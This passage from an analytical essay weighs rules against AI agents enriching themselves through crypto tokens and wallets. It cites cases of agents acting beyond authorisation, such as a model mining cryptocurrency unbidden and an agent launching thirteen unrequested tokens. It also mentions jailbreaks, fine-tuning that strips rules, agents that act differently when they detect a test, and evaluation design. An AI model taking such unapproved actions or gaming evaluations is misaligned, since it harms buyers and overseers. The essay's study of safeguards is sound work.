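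The most practical argument for a ban is that it is easy to test. A tester can compare the agent's wallet before and after a task. With the permission rule, the tester also has to judge whether the operator understood the agent's plan and whether buyers saw the disclosure before they paid. Subtle rules are also hard to teach. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec, several considerations already settle the answer, so the examples teach a model little about difficult cases. A ban should produce fewer difficult cases, as long as it is clear which assets belong to the agent.

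### Whose money is it?

It is often unclear whether an agent is enriching itself or the person who controls its wallet. Andy Ayrey held the keys to what was called Truth Terminal's wallet, and a court would probably have treated the contents as his or his company's. If only legal ownership counted, a ban on self-enrichment would forbid nothing, because an AI can't legally own anything.

Supporters of a ban can reply that control matters more than ownership. An asset would count as the agent's own if the agent could spend it without a person's approval. This test works well for a simple wallet. The money counts as the agent's if the wallet's key is on a server where the agent can use it, but not if every payment needs a person's signature.

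A ban on self-enrichment is harder to apply to shared money. Under the tax arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, the agent pays part of its surplus into a second wallet, which it shares with its developer. Suppose the agent may keep the first $1,000 and must pay half of the rest into the shared wallet. If it earns $3,000, it pays in $1,000 and keeps $2,000. Whether it has enriched itself by $2,000 or $3,000 depends on whether it can still spend from the shared wallet.

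The control test is also too broad. A company might let an agent run its online shop and use the shop's account to buy inventory. Every sale adds to the money the agent can spend, so the ban would stop it from selling anything. To fix this, the developer would have to exempt accounts whose owner has approved the arrangement and can stop it, which would make the ban a version of the permission rule.

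The model's prompt may also not establish who controls the money. It contains an address and perhaps a claim about who owns it. An operator can get around the ban by describing the agent's wallet as the company's.

### Other objections to a ban

A ban would block some lawful work. Agents can review code, write reports and do freelance jobs, and they are getting much better at such work. Qu and colleagues cited a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. Anthropic reported a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026.

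The best reply to this objection is that customers can pay the agent's operator, who can then give the agent a small allowance for expenses. This answers most of the objection, since the agent can still do the work. Only an agent with no one to accept payment on its behalf would have to stop earning, and supporters of a ban worry about exactly that kind of agent.

A more serious objection is that the ban does nothing about operators who use agents to enrich themselves. If the lawsuits are right, Zerebro's founders bought about 17% of the token's supply themselves, and ai16z's insiders sold near the peak price. No rule about the agent's wallet would have affected either. Agents may even make such conduct more likely. Marino and Juels cite research suggesting that well-meaning people are more inclined to act unethically when an agent acts for them.

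Supporters of a ban can answer that fraud law and usage policies already deal with dishonest operators, but nobody can punish an agent that has its own aims, so a rule in training may be the only restraint that works on it. That is a fair reply, and it would matter more if such agents became common. The closest documented case so far is the Alibaba model that mined cryptocurrency. Meanwhile, a ban could falsely reassure buyers, because an operator could truthfully advertise that its agent "cannot enrich itself" while selling tokens from several of the operator's own wallets.

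Anyone who has an open model's weights can train it further and may remove a developer's rule against self-enrichment. Such a rule would have affected Truth Terminal or Zerebro only if it had survived fine-tuning and, in Zerebro's case, reported jailbreaking.

But many operators never retrain their models. Aethernet ran on a model from Anthropic, and a careless operator is less likely than a dishonest one to retrain a model to remove a rule. Retraining can also backfire, because training a model on a narrow task can cause broad misalignment, as Betley and colleagues found in research that Marino and Juels cite. An operator who trains a model to hype coins may therefore end up with one that misbehaves in other ways. The ease of retraining is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but it doesn't make training useless.

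### Why the fraud rule is too weak

Marino and Juels acknowledge the view that AI safety may prove tractable, partly through better training. If so, a model that is honest and follows its instructions might not need a special rule about money. Agents could then earn freely, and developers wouldn't have to decide who owns each wallet.

A rule against fraud or deception would miss some cases, because an agent can take things without deceiving anyone. The Alibaba model mined cryptocurrency on processors the company was paying for, but the published account describes no lie. The permission rule would have covered this case, because nobody had authorised the mining. The PARADOX loop is similar. Its main problem was a series of launches nobody had asked for, and no one has shown that the agents misled buyers.

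The permission rule also has a large gap. An operator who wants a dishonest launch will authorise it, so the buyers' only protection is disclosure, and a model can disclose only what it knows. If the operator secretly buys through ten other wallets, the agent may tell buyers in good faith that the operator owns nothing. Even so, the permission rule is the best of the three because it covers the unapproved launch and the undisclosed holding without restricting ordinary paid work.

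### How to test for self-enrichment

A useful test would give an agent a reason to issue a token without suggesting that it do so. For example, the agent might run a small website for its operator, with instructions to keep it online. It has $120 in a wallet, a $500 server bill due in ten days, an account on a social network and a way to message the operator. It also has tools for launching tokens and for selling code reviews. The network, the market and the buyers are simulated.

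Researchers would mainly measure how often the agent launches a token without asking. They would also record whether it buys some of the supply, discloses the purchase, makes false claims to buyers, tells the operator what it has done, and stops when told to.

A model may launch tokens simply because it has a launch tool, so a high launch rate alone would not show that it is seeking gain. In the control condition, the tool works the same way, but all the fees and any reserved tokens go to an unrelated charity, and the agent knows this before it decides. If it launches just as many tokens in this condition, it is not launching them for the money.

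Suppose the agent launches a token in 24 of 200 runs when it gains and in 10 of 200 when it doesn't. The rates are 12% and 5%, a difference of 7 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 12.4 points, so the prospect of gain probably had an effect. With the same rates but only 50 runs in each condition, the interval would include zero.

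Two more versions would help explain such an effect. In one, the agent still receives the fees but somebody else has already paid the server bill, so the agent can't be launching tokens to cover it. In the other, the fees go to the operator. If the agent launches tokens as often for the operator's benefit as for its own, it is probably trying to be useful.

Researchers should also include harmless jobs, such as launching the client's disclosed token. Otherwise a model that refuses everything to do with crypto would get a perfect score.

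Researchers need a separate test of whether gifts from strangers influence an agent. They could invent 20 coins, put a small amount of ten of them, chosen at random, in the agent's wallet, and ask it to comment on all 20. If it consistently praises the ten it received more than the others, the gifts have influenced it.

Marino and Juels propose wider checks. They want developers to find out whether agents create scam contracts or hide their transactions, and whether agents without any crypto tools can learn to use a blockchain on their own. One way to check for that last ability would be to give the agent in the website test a browser instead of a launch tool.

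A model may behave differently if it detects that the buyers aren't real. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec tells models to treat side effects as real even if a task looks like an evaluation, but a model may not follow that instruction. Researchers should separately report any runs in which the model writes that it may be in a test.

### Safeguards outside the model

Allen and colleagues expect safeguards built into models to prove inadequate as agents gain more autonomy and access to infrastructure, and they call for defences in the surrounding system. For example, a wallet can limit payments to $500 a day even if somebody has retrained or jailbroken the model.

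The known cases suggest that they are right about tokens:

| Case | Likely effect of a training ban | Outside measure most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal and GOAT | Might have stopped endorsements once the wallet held GOAT | Disclosure of holdings with each post |
| Zerebro | Would have forbidden the launch as Yu described it; no effect if the founders made the token | Disclosure and lock-up of the founders' 17% |
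| ai16z | Would have forbidden the AI fund that buyers were promised, but not the alleged insider sales | Lock-ups |
| PARADOX loop | Probably none, since no gain to the agents is documented | A launchpad check |
| Alibaba's model | Uncertain, because the model was still in training | Tighter limits on network access |
| Lobstar Wilde | Would have ruled out the operator's whole project | A spending limit |
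| AIxbt | None | A spending limit |

ai16z is the strangest result. An AI that traded well with the fund's money would have been adding to its own project's assets, so the ban would have forbidden the honest version of the product. It would have had nothing to say about people trading in the AI's name.

**Spending limits** work best against accidents and theft. If Lobstar Wilde's wallet had refused to send more than 1% of its tokens at a time, the agent's mistake would have cost it tokens nominally worth about $4,400 instead of $441,000. A limit might also have saved most of the $100,000 that AIxbt sent to an attacker, unless the attacker could change the limit too. But a launch on pump.fun can cost as little as 0.02 SOL, so a limit low enough to prevent one would stop the agent from doing almost anything else.

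**Human approval** suits launches better, because an agent should rarely need to issue a token in a hurry. Marino and Juels suggest wallets that need a second signature and, for unusual payments, extra proof of approval such as a fingerprint or face scan. They also warn that an agent might deceive people into approving things without proper thought. This can happen without deception too, because too many trivial requests could teach users to confirm everything automatically, as the 2025 Model Spec pointed out. Approval also doesn't prevent a launch that the operator wants. Ayrey reportedly approved Truth Terminal's posts, and its endorsements of GOAT still appeared.

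**Disclosure of holdings** would have let Zerebro's buyers know that the founders allegedly owned about 17% of the supply. Careful buyers could already have found the launch wallet's 15% on the blockchain, but few people check the blockchain before buying a memecoin. More of them would have seen a statement beside the buy button. Ayrey disclosed his own GOAT holdings only after a typo had made followers suspicious. However, disclosure depends on honesty, and an operator planning a fraud will leave out the wallets that matter.

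**Lock-ups** don't depend on honesty in the same way, because a smart contract can hold the tokens until a set date. If a contract had locked the ai16z insiders' tokens for a year from the launch in October 2024, they could not have made the alleged sales near the peak or sold until long after the price had fallen by more than 90%. Other holders would still have lost most of their money, since the whole sector crashed. Tokens that insiders buy through undeclared wallets would escape the lock.

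Simple launchpad checks could have stopped the PARADOX loop. If Clanker had accepted only one launch an hour from any account, Aethernet would have created one token that night instead of thirteen. A launchpad could also require a person to confirm each request. Pump.fun already tells agents to consult their users before a launch and could enforce this, but it has little financial reason to, because it earns fees on every trade. An operator who disliked the checks could use another launchpad or deploy a token without one.

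### Stopping a contract after launch

Marino and Juels also propose "kill switches" for smart contracts that agents deploy. Somebody has to include the switch before deployment, as a function that lets whoever holds a chosen key halt some or all of the contract's operations. In their pyramid-scheme scenario, the function could stop new deposits and let victims withdraw whatever is left.

A token is trickier to shut off, because halting all transfers would also trap the people who had bought it. Dishonest creators already use this power to stop buyers from selling while the creators sell their own tokens. A safer switch would block purchases but still let holders sell.

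On a bonding curve, such a switch could return everyone's money, depending on who sells first. The pump.fun curve from earlier starts with 30 virtual SOL and 1,073 million tokens. Without fees, Anna would get 268 million tokens for 10 SOL. Ben would then get 161 million for another 10 SOL, because the price has risen. Somebody then stops all further purchases.

| Order of sale | Anna receives | Ben receives |
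|---|---|---|
| Anna sells first | 14.7 SOL | 5.3 SOL |
| Ben sells first | 10 SOL | 10 SOL |

The curve pays out 20 SOL whether the launchpad reverses the purchases or just leaves sales open. If it reversed them starting with the most recent, each buyer would get back exactly what they had paid. If it just left sales open, the fastest seller, probably a bot, would profit at the other's expense. Refunds also become more complicated once people have traded among themselves, and after graduation the money is in a pool with different rules, so a switch would have to work quickly. It could have helped with PARADOX and the other tokens of that night, whose launches people noticed and stopped within hours.

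Someone also has to hold the key to the switch that stops purchases. The agent might refuse to use it or lose access to it. An operator could sell its own tokens and then stop purchases, leaving everyone else to compete for what remains. A launchpad is better placed, though it would give up fees each time it used the switch. Requiring two of the three to agree may be safest.

Marino and Juels want to restrict controls like these to agents, since crypto users are unlikely to accept them for everyone. But a blockchain doesn't record whether an agent or a person deployed a contract. An operator could avoid the switch by having the agent write the contract and then signing the transaction by hand.
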